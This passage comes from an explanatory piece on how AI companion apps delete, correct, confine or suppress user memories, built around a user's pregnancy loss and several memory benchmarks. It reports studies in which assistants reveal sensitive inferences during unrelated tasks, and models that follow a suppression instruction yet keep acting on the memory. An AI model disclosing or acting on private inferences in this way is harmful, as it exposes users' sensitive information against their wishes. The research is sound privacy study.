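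Gaps in the links are easy to create. An assistant may use a tool that reads the memory without going through the software that records the links, and some material may never have had links. When Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on existing conversations between people, she had no record of which messages had influenced which, so the system could only delete the messages that matched the request. A company that introduced provenance now would have the same problem with years of older chats. It could treat every old message as a parent of every old summary, which is safe but would mean rewriting all the old summaries each time an old message was deleted.

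Even a complete graph covers only what the system tracks. *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that successfully deleting a closure from a memory store doesn't show that an agent's prompts, learned skills or additional trained weights are clean. Saleh and colleagues found that deleting the surviving summary brought recovery to zero, but their software had exact information about what each summary contained, and they don't extend the finding to memories that a model has written freely.

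### What a user can check

Mara could question the companion after a deletion, as Jarin and colleagues did with commercial products after waiting 48 hours, but a reassuring answer would be weak evidence that the data was gone. According to *Beyond Private Training* (2026), no answer can show whether the search software still reads and scores embeddings marked as deleted, which can happen in almost every search. The paper proposes excluding deleted entries before scoring and issuing a certificate that an outsider can check.

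With LinEra, whether a message is erased depends on whether its keys are gone. Ameur and colleagues argue that a company using it could show that no key to the deleted message exists anywhere, which they consider stronger than a receipt. It is stronger against a thief who breaks in after the deletion, but their proof assumes that the attacker did not have the secret *S* before then, and the company always had it. If an employee or an automatic backup saved an old copy of *S*, everything Mara deleted would be readable again, and neither she nor the company's other staff might know. An independent inspection of the hardware that holds the keys would be better evidence than the company's assurance, although it still could not prove that nobody had copied them earlier.

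Mara can check the app's records before the deletion if it shows her a list of everything it would remove, as Ohrimenko proposes. She knows that her profile mentions the loss. If the list for the March message leaves out that line of the profile, she can tell, without seeing any of the app's files, that its record of what each item was made from is incomplete.

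## Secrets that can be worked out from what remains

Even if the list is complete and the app erases everything Mara wrote about the pregnancy, along with the closure of each message, her requests about the leave and the cot remain. Together, they still reveal that she is pregnant.

Ameur and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by assuming that a user's messages are independent of one another. That assumption fails for Mara, who cancelled the leave because she had lost the pregnancy.

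### What it takes to forget a secret

*MemCut*, a benchmark from October 2026, sets out what a deletion would have to achieve. It separates the messages that state a secret, called the *disclosure*, from the messages that support it without stating it, called the *evidence*. A *sufficient set* is a combination of evidence that reveals the secret and would no longer do so if any message were missing from it. Writing *D* for the disclosure and 𝒮 for the collection of all sufficient sets, a deletion *X* forgets the secret when

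*D* ⊆ *X*, and *X* ∩ *S* ≠ ∅ for every *S* in 𝒮.

In words, the deletion has to include every message that states the secret and at least one message from every combination that implies it.

For Mara, *D* contains the March message, the message about the loss and her June request to forget. The only sufficient set is {leave, cot}, so once *D* is deleted, removing either of the two remaining messages is enough to prevent the secret from being worked out.

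More evidence makes this harder. Suppose Mara also asked in April for a dinner without soft cheese or wine, and that any two of the three messages would reveal her secret. The sufficient sets are now {leave, cot}, {leave, dinner} and {cot, dinner}. Deleting the cot message breaks two of them but not {leave, dinner}, so she has to delete any two of the messages. The researchers call a group of evidence messages that breaks every sufficient set a *cut*.

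Research on removing facts from a model's weights uses a similar idea. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if a removed fact can still be deduced from the facts the model keeps. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as working backwards from a fact to the premises that support it and choosing which of them to remove.

### 456 secrets and their trails

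*MemCut* hides 456 hand-designed secrets in 15 fictional conversations about work, family and friends. Each conversation covers one to three months and averages about 2,900 turns. GPT-6 phrased the dialogue, and the researchers checked every turn against their design, which took at least twelve hours per conversation.

Each secret has about eight turns of evidence, spread over eight sessions. These turns form about 16 sets, each sufficient to infer the secret. Each secret also has about 27 look-alikes, which resemble the evidence but don't support the secret. The smallest number of turns that must be deleted to break every sufficient set averages three and never exceeds five.

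In a test of whether a secret can still be recovered, a model answers a question with four options. It may decline, and its answer counts only if it picks the right option when the options are shown in two orders. A model that read all the evidence for a secret recovered it in 96% to 99% of cases. It never did so from the question alone or from the single most useful piece of evidence, so it must have combined several messages to answer correctly. But one of the options states the secret, so the test is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering something nobody had thought of.

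### Why asking the assistant misleads

*MemCut* asks each question in two ways. *Native recovery* is the share of secrets the assistant gets right using its own search. *Residual recovery* is the share the same model gets right when the researchers skip the search and give it every surviving item that came from the evidence or the disclosure.

If Mara asks her companion whether she has ever been pregnant, she is testing native recovery. The search might return the cot message but not the leave request, and the companion might truthfully answer that it has no record of a pregnancy. Both messages would still be in the store, and anyone who read them together could infer that she had been pregnant.

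The researchers tested five memory designs with four models. They first deleted each disclosure and its closure. Then they searched the store with the user's request, collected 20 candidate turns and deleted ten, either the ten ranked highest or ten picked by a language model. Deleting ten turns is enough to remove all the evidence for any secret if the search finds it. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with a design that stores every turn word for word.

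| What the researchers deleted | Native recovery | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 100% |
| The disclosure | 60% | 98% |
| The disclosure and the ten highest-ranked turns | 23% | 60% |
| The disclosure and ten turns chosen by the model | 10% | 44% |

After the researchers deleted the disclosures, residual recovery was 85% to 99% across all the designs and models. After ten more deletions guided by a model, it was still 39% to 76%.

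In the last row of the table, a user who tested the assistant by asking would find one secret in ten, while the memory still supported more than four in ten. The researchers measure this gap with the *hidden-risk share*,

(residual − native) / residual,

which is 77% in that row and was 5% before any deletion. It rose in all 20 combinations of design and model. Deletion therefore made asking a worse test than it had been before, probably because the search that chooses what to delete resembles the search that answers questions. Evidence that one misses, the other is likely to miss too.

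An upgrade like the ones ChatGPT has had since 2024 could also bring back evidence that today's search misses. The new system might connect two messages that the old one never retrieved together, without Mara doing anything to cause it.

Residual recovery is also limited as a measure of danger, because the researchers know which turns are evidence and can give the model exactly those. A thief with Mara's files would have to find the two messages among months of conversation. A company couldn't calculate the figure for its own product without first finding the clues, because nobody has labelled the evidence in a real user's store.

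### Why the search misses the clues

A similarity search returns messages that resemble the user's request, but the clues to a secret are often about something else. In one example from *MemCut*, the user asks the assistant to forget that a company hired Arden, a consultancy owned by the wife of the company's finance chief. The evidence consists of seven ordinary records, including a contract with Arden, a filing that names Nina Shah as Arden's owner, a note about a dinner hosted by Ravi Shah and his wife Nina, and a staff list that gives Ravi's job as finance chief.

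The secret depends on four links: the company hired Arden, Nina owns Arden, Nina is married to Ravi, and Ravi is the finance chief. Two records support each link, and deleting both records for any one link is enough to keep the secret from being worked out. The search ranked the seven records 3rd, 14th, 22nd, 36th, 45th, 53rd and 141st. Many of the records ranked between them were look-alikes, such as a booking at the Arden Hotel.

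With 20 candidates, the model saw two of the records and deleted both, but they belonged to different links, so all four links remained. With 30, it also saw a note that Ravi had hired Arden. Deleting that note would have broken the first link, but it looked routine and the model kept it. The model saw and deleted both records of the marriage only with 50 candidates.

A broader test showed the same pattern. The researchers varied the number of candidates and the number of deletions separately on 144 of the secrets, using three memory designs and two models. Deleting all 20 candidates instead of ten lowered residual recovery by at most 6.5 percentage points. Widening the search to 60 candidates while still deleting ten lowered it by 12.5 to 23.9 points, but 31% to 58% of the secrets remained recoverable.

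Secrets that link several people or organisations, like the one about Arden, were the hardest to remove. On average, 72% survived the model-guided deletions, compared with 24% of those that depended on adding up values, such as several payments that make up a debt. Mara's case is somewhere between the two. A search for "pregnancy" would probably find the cot, which is close in meaning, and miss the leave request. Deleting the cot is enough if those are her only two clues, but not if she also asked for the dinner.

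### Clues that nobody planted

Every secret in *MemCut* has a complete trail by design. In *MemLeak*, Wang and Zhang (2026) studied clues that are merely related to a deleted fact. They invented 113 people with 20 facts each, such as a job, a home town or a hobby, and generated pictures for 38 of them. When they deleted facts from text memory and asked about them directly, the systems that could delete revealed fewer than 1% of those facts.

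The researchers then took 300 deleted facts from the users with pictures and gave a model only what each user had kept. The model worked out 18.3% of the deleted facts from the remaining text. It worked out 12.0% from the remaining pictures, even after the researchers had removed every picture filed under the deleted fact. With neither text nor pictures, it worked out none. The model reconstructed one user's deleted preference for diving in warm tropical water from pictures of a dive watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast, which the system had filed under other facts.

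Nearly half of the facts that leaked through pictures could not be recovered from the text, so an app that checked only Mara's messages could miss the clue in a photo of her spare room with a cot in the corner.

The rates are much lower than those in *MemCut*, which was designed so that the evidence is always sufficient. The rate for an ordinary fact may be closer to 18% than to 98%, but both studies used invented people, and neither shows how often real conversations contain enough evidence to work out a fact. A pregnancy changes what someone eats, buys and asks of an employer, so it probably leaves more clues than an interest in diving.

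An assistant can reveal what it has inferred even when the user hasn't asked a question. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) contains 288 invented cases in which a sensitive connection appears only when an agent combines several sessions. It tests whether the agent states that connection during an ordinary task that doesn't require it. *InferPriv* (2026) looks for similar leaks in routine messages, such as those arranging travel or meals. If Mara asked her companion to decline a baby shower invitation, the companion might tell the host that Mara had had a difficult spring.

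### Removing clues without removing everything else

An app can meet *MemCut*'s condition by removing only about three of the eight turns. It does not have to erase every clue, which may be too much to expect when almost everything people say is connected to something else they have said. But a system can aim for the smallest cut only if it knows which combinations of turns reveal the secret. The systems in the study did not know this, and each additional piece of evidence they removed lowered residual recovery by about 13 points. At that rate, recovery would reach zero only after about eight turns had been removed, nearly the whole trail.

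How many memories a system deletes unnecessarily depends on how it looks for clues to the secret. For one combination of design and model, *MemCut* counts how many of the additional memories deleted were not evidence for the secret.

| Candidates | Turns deleted | Deleted turns that were not evidence | Residual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 20 | 20 | 15.5 | 51% |
| 60 | 10 | 4.5 | 40% |

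Searching more widely removed more of the trail and fewer unrelated turns, while deleting more from the same short list removed ten more unrelated turns but almost no more of the trail. The study did not measure how much less useful the assistant became. Users may also need some of the evidence, as Mara may need the cot message until the shop has paid her.

Deletion can also remove too much. Xie and colleagues found that the memory system LangMem deleted a user's street address even though no request concerned it. Wang and Zhang had a model check the remaining pictures and remove any that seemed related to a deleted fact. The rate of recovering deleted facts from pictures fell from 12.0% to 2.0%, but the model also flagged 21% of the pictures the users had kept.

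A system can also delete too little. *HEAMS* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model to select for deletion items that state or repeat the fact, including the assistant's replies, but not items that only share its topic. That protects unrelated memories, but by design it would also keep Mara's leave request and cot refund.

*Meaningful Data Erasure in the Presence of Dependencies* (Chakraborty, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for databases that falls between these extremes. It requires only that nobody can infer more about a deleted value than they could before the user entered it. In the paper's example, a record contains the area code 949 and, added later, the city of Irvine, which has two area codes. If the user deleted the code but the city remained, a reader could narrow the code to those two, so the city must be deleted too. If the user had entered the city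 first, it could stay, because a reader could have made the same inference before the code was entered.

Taking the order into account can greatly reduce the number of extra deletions. On a set of Twitter data, their method deleted an average of 0.3 extra values for each value a user erased, compared with 321 for the best method that ignored the order. The standard wouldn't prevent many of the extra deletions in Mara's case, because all her clues came after the March message. It also relies on a list of rules, such as which codes belong to which city. Conversations have no such list, so a model would have to judge what a cancelled leave request suggests.

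### Letting Mara choose

Since no rule settles which clues to remove, the app could find them, show them to Mara and let her decide. She could choose one of the three to keep, perhaps the cot message, and delete the other two. To find the clues, the app would have to search beyond mentions of the pregnancy. *MemCut* proposes following the people and firms named in a request, which would find every clue in the Arden example, but it does not test this as a way to delete. Mara's request names nobody, so the app might instead ask a model what else a pregnancy affects and then search for leave, baby equipment and food.

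For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues built a tool that reads someone's ChatGPT history, draws conclusions the person never stated and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated their comfort with 215 conclusions about themselves. The average was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the users were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Some wanted a wrong conclusion corrected or removed, while others accepted an accurate one but wanted to limit who could use it. Automatically removing every clue to such conclusions would treat both responses the same way.

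The display can also upset people. One participant saw a conclusion about how she had persevered while caring for someone and studying, and said it was "bringing back memories of those struggles". To spare Mara that, the app could offer to remove the smallest cut without showing her the messages.

Tools that check a message before the user sends it don't solve the problem of users leaving clues. Some browser extensions highlight names and other personal details, but *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that they are not very effective against indirect hints, such as a landmark that identifies a city. Mara also had no reason in May to disguise a refund request.

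Even a well-chosen deletion has two weaknesses, which *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) describes for databases. First, the choice of what to delete can be a clue. If a log shows that the app removed a leave request and a cot refund in response to one request, anyone who reads the log can make the same guess as before. Second, new data can restore an inference that a deletion had blocked. Mara might keep the leave request, delete the other clues and then mention in September that this would have been the month. To catch that, the app would have to check her new messages against the secret, which means keeping a record of what she asked it to forget.

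## Correcting a memory that is wrong or out of date

Mara would lose many conversations if the app deleted its record of her pregnancy, everything derived from that record and the clues that point to the pregnancy. If she only wants the companion to stop treating September as her due date, the app can correct its memory instead. How it should correct the memory depends on what is wrong with it.

### Four kinds of repair

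Suppose the app's store contained these four lines by the summer.

| Stored line | What is wrong with it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "Due in December" | It was never true, because Mara wrote September | Replace a false fact |
| "Due in September" | It was true in March and stopped being true in May | Mark a true fact as past |
| "Mara plans to quit her job" | The app guessed this when she cancelled her leave | Remove a wrong inference |
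| "Mara is a grieving mother" | The loss is real, but she would never describe herself this way | Change how a true fact is described |

The app can simply replace "Due in December", since Mara has no use for a record of its mistake. "Due in September" is part of her history, and she may want to keep it as long as the companion knows the pregnancy is over. If left unchanged, that entry becomes more harmful over time. In March it helped the companion talk about her plans, but in September it would prompt a question about the baby.

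Updating memories by date alone would make this worse. ChatGPT rewrites a planned trip as a past one once the date has passed, and the same rule would turn Mara's due date into "had a baby in September".

A wrong inference often has no correct value to replace it, and the app can make the same inference again from the same messages. The description of Mara as a grieving mother is harder for software to catch, because it contradicts nothing in her messages and only she can say which words she accepts.

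### How updates work and how they fail

The simplest method is overwriting, in which the system finds the old memory, deletes it and stores the new one. This fails if the search misses the old memory, as happened with Mara's due date in May. It can also delete too much. In *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026), software grouped statements about the same fact and kept only the newest in each group. GPT-4o-mini often put different facts into one group, so the software deleted some that were still true. The model extracted both of the groups it needed for only 34 of 100 questions. Mara's app could make the same mistake by treating a dentist's appointment in June as a new version of her scan date.

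Overwriting a memory may also leave the old value in a history table. According to *HEAMS*, mem0 copies deleted text to its history table and gives developers an operation for reading a memory's history. Keeping the old value suits a fact that used to be true, but not a false one that the user wanted gone.

Another method is to add a newer entry and rely on the model to prefer it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, tested this on 74 questions about facts that had changed. For each question, they gave the model four numbered statements and told it that higher numbers were newer. When only the current fact and three unrelated statements were included, both models answered every question correctly. When the old version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer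 repeated the old value.

These are small models, and the test probably exaggerates the problem. Many of the old values were real facts, such as Beaumarchais having written *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the updates were invented. A model's training data wouldn't support a personal detail, such as Mara being due in September, in the same way.

But the system may hold more copies of the old value than of the new one. In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) stored an outdated answer to each of 190 questions in four memory systems, then added a verified correction. If the system had stored the old answer only once, the model answered correctly 98% of the time, even when the system had searched for the old answer six times before the correction. If each search had also written a new memory based on the old answer, accuracy after the same correction fell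 to between 64% and 68%. The copies kept almost the same share of the search results through 30 later queries. If Mara's companion had written a note about September every time they discussed her plans, her one message about the loss would have competed with all those notes in later searches.

Li and colleagues reduced the problem by admitting only one memory from each original source and excluding that source once a verified correction contradicted it. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0%, partly because a final check could insert the verified answer. The method requires a record of which source each memory came from, which the benchmark supplied.

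A third method keeps both versions and marks the old one as replaced. In *MindMemOS* (2026), a background process finds the conflict, archives the older memory and links the two with a "supersedes" label, so that ordinary searches return only the newer one. This suits information that was once correct, such as a due date that has since changed. The method depends on the system identifying which memory is newer, and *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that many systems keep the values but lose their sources and the order of updates.

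Finally, the system may restore the error the next time it rewrites the summary, if it reads an older summary or the original message. A corrected profile line therefore lasts only if the app also corrects the texts it came from. Researchers seem to have tested this very little. *HEAMS* combines ten benchmarks and lists which duties of a memory system each one covers, and none covers keeping memories consistent when the system summarises or merges them.

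### When the correction repeats the fact

If Mara moves to another city, the app can store the new city without naming the old one. It can't correct its memory of her pregnancy this way, because nothing has taken the pregnancy's place. "Mara is no longer pregnant" is accurate, but its embedding is close to those of other texts about pregnancy, so the app could retrieve it during a conversation about a friend's baby.

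A versioned entry avoids some of this. The app could keep "Due in September" and record in a separate field that it stopped being true in May. Searches would skip the entry, and the app would not need to write a new sentence about the loss. But the companion would then have no record of the loss, which it needs in order to avoid the subject.

### What the benchmarks reward

Four benchmarks often used to test updated or deleted memories differ in how they treat an answer that includes the old value.

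LongMemEval, which asks questions about long simulated chat histories, has a category for facts that changed. *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) reproduces the instructions given to the model that grades this category. An answer can include earlier information as long as it also gives the updated answer. "You were due in September, but you lost the pregnancy in May" would therefore pass, although Mara may find it very upsetting to read.

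Scores on LongMemEval are now high. *MemStrata* (2026) reports a score of 95% across all 500 questions with a 27-billion-weight Qwen model running locally, but warns that this doesn't prove that outdated facts no longer cause errors. In *Fortunate Recall* (2026), adding software to manage the life cycle of memories raised the overall score on 317 questions by 2.2 points but lowered accuracy on the update questions by 6.4 points. An earlier version reported a 6.4-point gain, which the researchers withdrew because they could find no surviving record of it.

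*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) presents MemoryAgentBench, which includes a test of "selective forgetting". Systems received long numbered lists of facts in which later statements contradicted earlier ones, and were told that the higher number was correct. Some questions needed one fact and others needed several. On the longest list, GPT-5-mini did best, scoring 78% on single-fact questions and 28% on multi-fact questions. Mem0, using the weaker GPT-4o-mini, scored 18% and 2%. Zep, a memory product that marks outdated facts as invalid, scored 7% and 3% with the same model, so keeping old versions of facts doesn't guarantee good answers.

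Low scores on this benchmark don't always show a failure to forget. In *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) wrote a simple program that always uses the newest statement about a fact. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 75.0% correctly. For 67 questions, the expected answer depended on a statement that a later one in the list had replaced. For example, one list first gives New Delhi as the capital of India and later gives Grosseto, but the expected answer is New Delhi.

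"Newest wins" is a poor rule for Mara's app. A false memory regenerated from an old summary in July would outrank her message from May. People also rarely restate a fact to change it. When Mara asked to cancel her leave, she cast doubt on several older memories without mentioning them. *STALE* (2026) tests whether a system notices such changes, rejects questions that assume the old situation, and answers according to the new one.

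Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, introduced Memora, which penalises answers that use outdated memories. It simulates ten people talking to an assistant for a week, a month or three months, with about 2,000 sessions per person over the longest period. Each question has a list of facts that the answer must include and a list of outdated ones it must leave out. The score is

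max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *A*)),

where *P* is the share of required facts included, *A* is the share of outdated facts left out, and *λ* is the share of the question's criteria that concern outdated facts. If a question has three required facts and one outdated fact, an answer that includes all four scores 1 − ¼ = 0.75. The penalty is mild for someone like Mara, for whom one mention of the baby could spoil the whole answer.

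Six memory systems scored between 40 and 72 out of 100 on questions about remembering after a simulated week, and between 15 and 41 after three months. The average penalty for using outdated facts grew from 18.2 to 29.5 points out of a possible 300 across the three kinds of task. All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, so newer models might do better. Uddin and colleagues read 25 wrong recommendations from the system that did best at recommending and attributed 16 to outdated memories. In one case, the system recommended a historical biography to a user who had switched from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

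*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) introduces ForgetEval, which tests what a memory store returns without asking a model to answer. It covers replaced facts, expired facts, chains of updates, and requests to delete everything about a person or an identifier. After each change, the test searches the store, and the system passes only if the top ten results contain the right text and none of the forbidden text. The table shows results on 385 difficult cases. Lethe is Yang's own memory store.

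| System and method | Chains of updates | Update in different words | One half of a two-fact sentence | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mem0, told to replace the old fact | 92% | 82% | 0% | 68% |
| mem0, with a model deciding what to do | 10% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Lethe, told to replace the old fact | 92% | 82% | 0% | 63% |
| Lethe, told to replace it, with a model planning the edit | 92% | 82% | 78% | 92% |

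When mem0 let its model choose how to handle a new fact, the model tended to link it to the old one and keep both. Yang ran mem0 with DeepSeek-V3, but its instructions were written for an OpenAI model, so its usual setup may do better. The column on two-fact sentences shows why an app may need a model to edit memories. If one memory says that Mara is tired at work and due in September, a system that can only replace whole memories can't remove the due date without also losing the fact that she is tired at work.

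The tests may overstate how well all these systems perform. Pass rates fell to between 28% and 51% on 77 cases written by outside contributors. Yang's test also checks for exact text, so it would miss a paraphrase.

Of the tests described here, the one in *HEAMS* comes closest to what Mara needs. Each of its 100 scenarios changes one fact in a chain of related facts and asks the agent to delete another. When asked about facts that depend on the change, the agent must give only the updated answer, and it gets no credit for forgetting a fact it never learned.

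*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also scores outdated answers separately from other errors, using 234 scenarios. Adding one model call to work out what is currently true improved six existing systems by 32 to 67 percentage points. The structure this adds accounted for 15 to 32 of those points, judging by a comparison in which the model received equally long text without it. Existing products might therefore improve considerably without replacing their memory stores.

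### Editing by the user or by the system

Two research prototypes let people edit an assistant's memory directly. *Memory Sandbox* (Huang, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) shows memories as objects that users can view, change, summarise and share between conversations. It was designed to explore how people might manage an assistant's memory, and is more a source of ideas than evidence that editing works.

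*Semantic Commit* (Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents software that finds stored entries that conflict with new information a user adds and suggests how to resolve each one. Twelve people tried it on game design documents and on lists of memories like ChatGPT's. The software could revise the whole list at once, but half of them first had it flag the conflicts without changing anything and then resolved them one at a time. The study is small, but it suggests that many people want to see what a correction will affect before they accept it.

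Being able to see the memory may matter in itself. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated a chatbot with memory more favourably when they could see what it remembered than when they couldn't. But keeping a list of memories up to date takes effort. Xu and colleagues compared editing memories after the fact with their own prototype, which applies rules that the user sets in advance. The 15 participants found the rules easier to use and liked not having to deal with each disclosure separately.

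Rules set in advance can't correct a fact that was true when the user shared it but has since changed, so the user or the system has to notice the change. Mara knows that the due date has passed, that the guess about her job is wrong and which wording she can accept. European law also gives her a right to have inaccurate data about her corrected. But she can edit only the lines she can see, and she has to read each one, which may upset her. The system can search every line for her, but it may miss what a cancelled leave request implies.

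Yang's results suggest combining the two. The systems did well when they were explicitly told to replace a fact, and best when a model worked out how to make the change. Mara could say once that the due date no longer applies, and the app could use its provenance records to find and update the other lines that depend on it. The app should offer her a preview but let her skip it.

The app should be more careful about excluding old memories on its own initiative. In Li and colleagues' tests, their filter cut accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2% when the correction was missing or unreliable, because it removed old information without a reliable replacement. If the app only suspects that a fact is out of date, it can stop relying on that fact until Mara says more.

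If a user changes "grieving mother" to "had a miscarriage in May", the app should store her edit as a source message and give it priority over its own descriptions. Otherwise the next weekly summary may restore the old phrase.

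## Keeping a memory but limiting its use

Mara may want to keep the app's accurate record of her loss, perhaps to reread one day, but keep it out of her evening chats. The app can suppress the memory, telling the companion not to bring it up, or quarantine it, so that the companion can't use it at all. It can also use *confinement*, which lets the companion use a memory in only one place, such as a single project or character. With *exclusion*, the companion can use what Mara says about a topic during the conversation, but the app never saves a memory of it. The table compares all four.

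| Arrangement | Who can still read the text | Can it shape answers silently? | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | The company and Mara, while the chat exists | Only in that conversation | Allow the chat into memory, or tell the companion again |
| Suppression by instruction | The model, the company and Mara | Yes | Remove the instruction |
| Confinement | The model in the chosen place, the company and Mara | Yes there, and elsewhere if the boundary leaks | Widen the boundary |
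| Quarantine | The company and whoever reviews the entry | No, if the app also holds back everything derived from it | Release the entry |

None of the four controls deletes what the company has already stored, so they do little for Mara if she is worried about a leak. Exclusion helps most because it leaves fewer copies.

### Telling the model not to mention it

The simplest way to suppress a memory is to add a line to the model's instructions, such as "do not mention the pregnancy". Because the line has to name the subject, the app mentions the pregnancy in the model's input in every conversation, even when a memory search would not have returned it.

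*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested how well models obey such an instruction, using 2,500 prompts that each invite a particular word, as a question about the capital of France invites "Paris". When the model had less than a 20% chance of producing the word without any instruction, it used the word despite the instruction in 5% of cases. When the chance was 80% or more, it did so in 44%. Mara's instruction would therefore hold during a chat about her tax return, where she hardly needs it, but would be most likely to fail when she mentioned her sister's baby, which is when she needs it most.

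Naming a forbidden word may also make a model more likely to use it. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) told nine open models not to mention a word, then added filler text of varying length. The word was more likely to appear soon after the instruction than after the longest filler, when the instruction had lost most of its effect. This rebound was strongest when the filler was on a related subject. One of the largest models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound, and current assistants are much more capable, so they may follow such instructions better. Both papers also used artificial prompts with one forbidden word, whereas a companion has to avoid a subject in any wording.

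A model can also obey the instruction and still act on the memory, for instance by steering Mara towards a quieter job. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) found that text in a model's context can change its decisions even when the text gives no reason for a different answer, and that known remedies only partly prevent this.

Irrelevant memories can also distort a model's answers. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a short list of memories about an invented user and a question about another part of that user's life, which the models could answer without the memories. In the median model, the memories wrongly influenced the answer in 53% of the 200 cases. The researchers had selected cases that made other models fail, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower. A model's performance on questions that did need a memory was only weakly related to how well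 it ignored irrelevant ones.

Users can notice this kind of influence. One person told Guo and colleagues about a role-play character who put the user's hand in his pocket, repeating a gesture from an earlier scene without referring to it.

### Withholding the memory from the model

The alternative is a filter that runs before the model reads anything. The app searches its store as usual, and ordinary software checks each result for a mark such as "blocked". The model receives only the remaining results, so it can't mention or act on the blocked ones. Microsoft (2026) recommends this kind of control in *Guarding AI Memory*, an account of how it protects its workplace assistant, because "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary".

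*HEAMS* gives two more reasons for putting control in the memory system. An assistant working on a task tends to use any information that helps. A user may also connect several assistants to one memory, and if each set its own rules, one assistant with lax rules could expose everything in the memory. In the experiments, rules limiting what the memory system may return reduced inappropriate disclosures but made the assistant less helpful.

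A mark on a memory has no effect unless software checks it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five memory systems with workplace rules that no longer applied, along with their replacements. One old rule, for example, let a single reviewer approve a software release. They then asked ordinary questions about the subject. Two systems returned both versions and ranked the old one first in every scenario, and agents that read the results took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. The systems ranked results by similarity and gave the agent only the text, so the agent could not tell which rule was current.

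Shen and colleagues then built a guard between the agent and the store that holds back invalid records. It worked wherever it could read the mark or the two rules plainly contradicted each other. One system, Zep, doesn't pass its marks on, so an application that uses it can't filter on them. Mara's app would have to check for the block on every search and also block the summaries and profile lines derived from the entry.

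A filter has a drawback too, because the companion can't steer around the loss without information about it. A second program could read the blocked memory and check each draft before Mara sees it. If a draft touched on the subject, the program would request another without giving the reason. This would slow the replies, and the program could still miss the subject when it appeared in unfamiliar words.

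### Confining a memory to one place

Mara might be glad that her companion knows about the loss but not want it to draw on that knowledge when she writes to her manager. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies contextual integrity to this harm, which it calls contextual migration. It proposes that systems store and enforce the limits that came with a disclosure, instead of retrieving whatever seems relevant.

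Some people create these limits themselves. The disabled adults whom Taheri and colleagues interviewed kept separate accounts and personas so that information they gave one would not reach another. ChatGPT similarly uses information from locked chats in other locked chats but not in ordinary ones.

To enforce a boundary, the app has to tag each memory with the place it came from and search only those with the right tag. Derived memories make this harder. If the app writes one profile from all of Mara's conversations, the loss can reach her work project through the profile even though the original message stays where it was. The app could write a separate profile for each place. It could instead apply each source's limits to every memory derived from it, but then one confined message would confine the whole profile.

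Confinement would also require Mara to tell each character about her allergies. Taheri and colleagues' participants accepted an assistant bringing back something they had disclosed if it was relevant to the task, and accepted it more readily if the assistant said where the information came from. This more flexible rule would work well for Mara's allergies but not for her loss, because the announcement is what she wants to avoid.

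Little is known about how well current systems respect such boundaries. None of the ten benchmarks in *HEAMS* tests whether a system follows a user's own rules about where a memory may come up, or whether it asks permission when the user has told it to.

### Choosing in advance what to leave out

Users who want to keep something out of an AI's memory have to decide that before it is stored. Xu and colleagues collected 179 incidents from 146 AI users in the United States and sorted them into 15 categories to show what people would leave out. No new category appeared after the first 143 incidents, and the researchers recruited 50 more people to check that nothing was missing.

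| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Personal identifying information | An address or workplace |
| Health | A diagnosis or medication |
| Finances | Debt, income or purchases |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | A lawsuit or an immigration case |
| Professional identity and career | Looking for a job while still employed |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Reproductive experiences |
| Romantic and intimate relationships | A breakup |
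| Family and close relations | Private facts about a relative |
| Risky interpersonal relationships | Tension with a friend or colleague |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosure | Shame, loneliness or despair |
| Negative self-image | A feeling of inadequacy |
| Adverse life events and trauma | A death or an assault |
| Stigmatised or taboo activities | Behaviour that others may condemn |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry |
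| Ideological beliefs | Religion or politics |

Several of these aren't on the usual lists of sensitive data. Anthropic's description of its sensitive-topics setting for Claude, for example, doesn't include emotional vulnerability, negative self-image or conflicts with other people. Like the survey's other results, the list can't show how common each kind is.

Xu and colleagues built these categories into FENCE, their prototype that keeps sensitive conversations out of memory and deletes them after a countdown:

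1. During set-up, the user chooses which categories to protect. All 15 are switched on at first.
2. A small language model, running locally, labels each new message with the categories it fits.
3. If a label matches a protected category, the whole conversation becomes "vanishing" and the countdown starts. The assistant can still use the conversation to reply.
4. A banner names the category. The user can switch the conversation to "protected", which keeps it in the chat history but out of memory, or to "normal".

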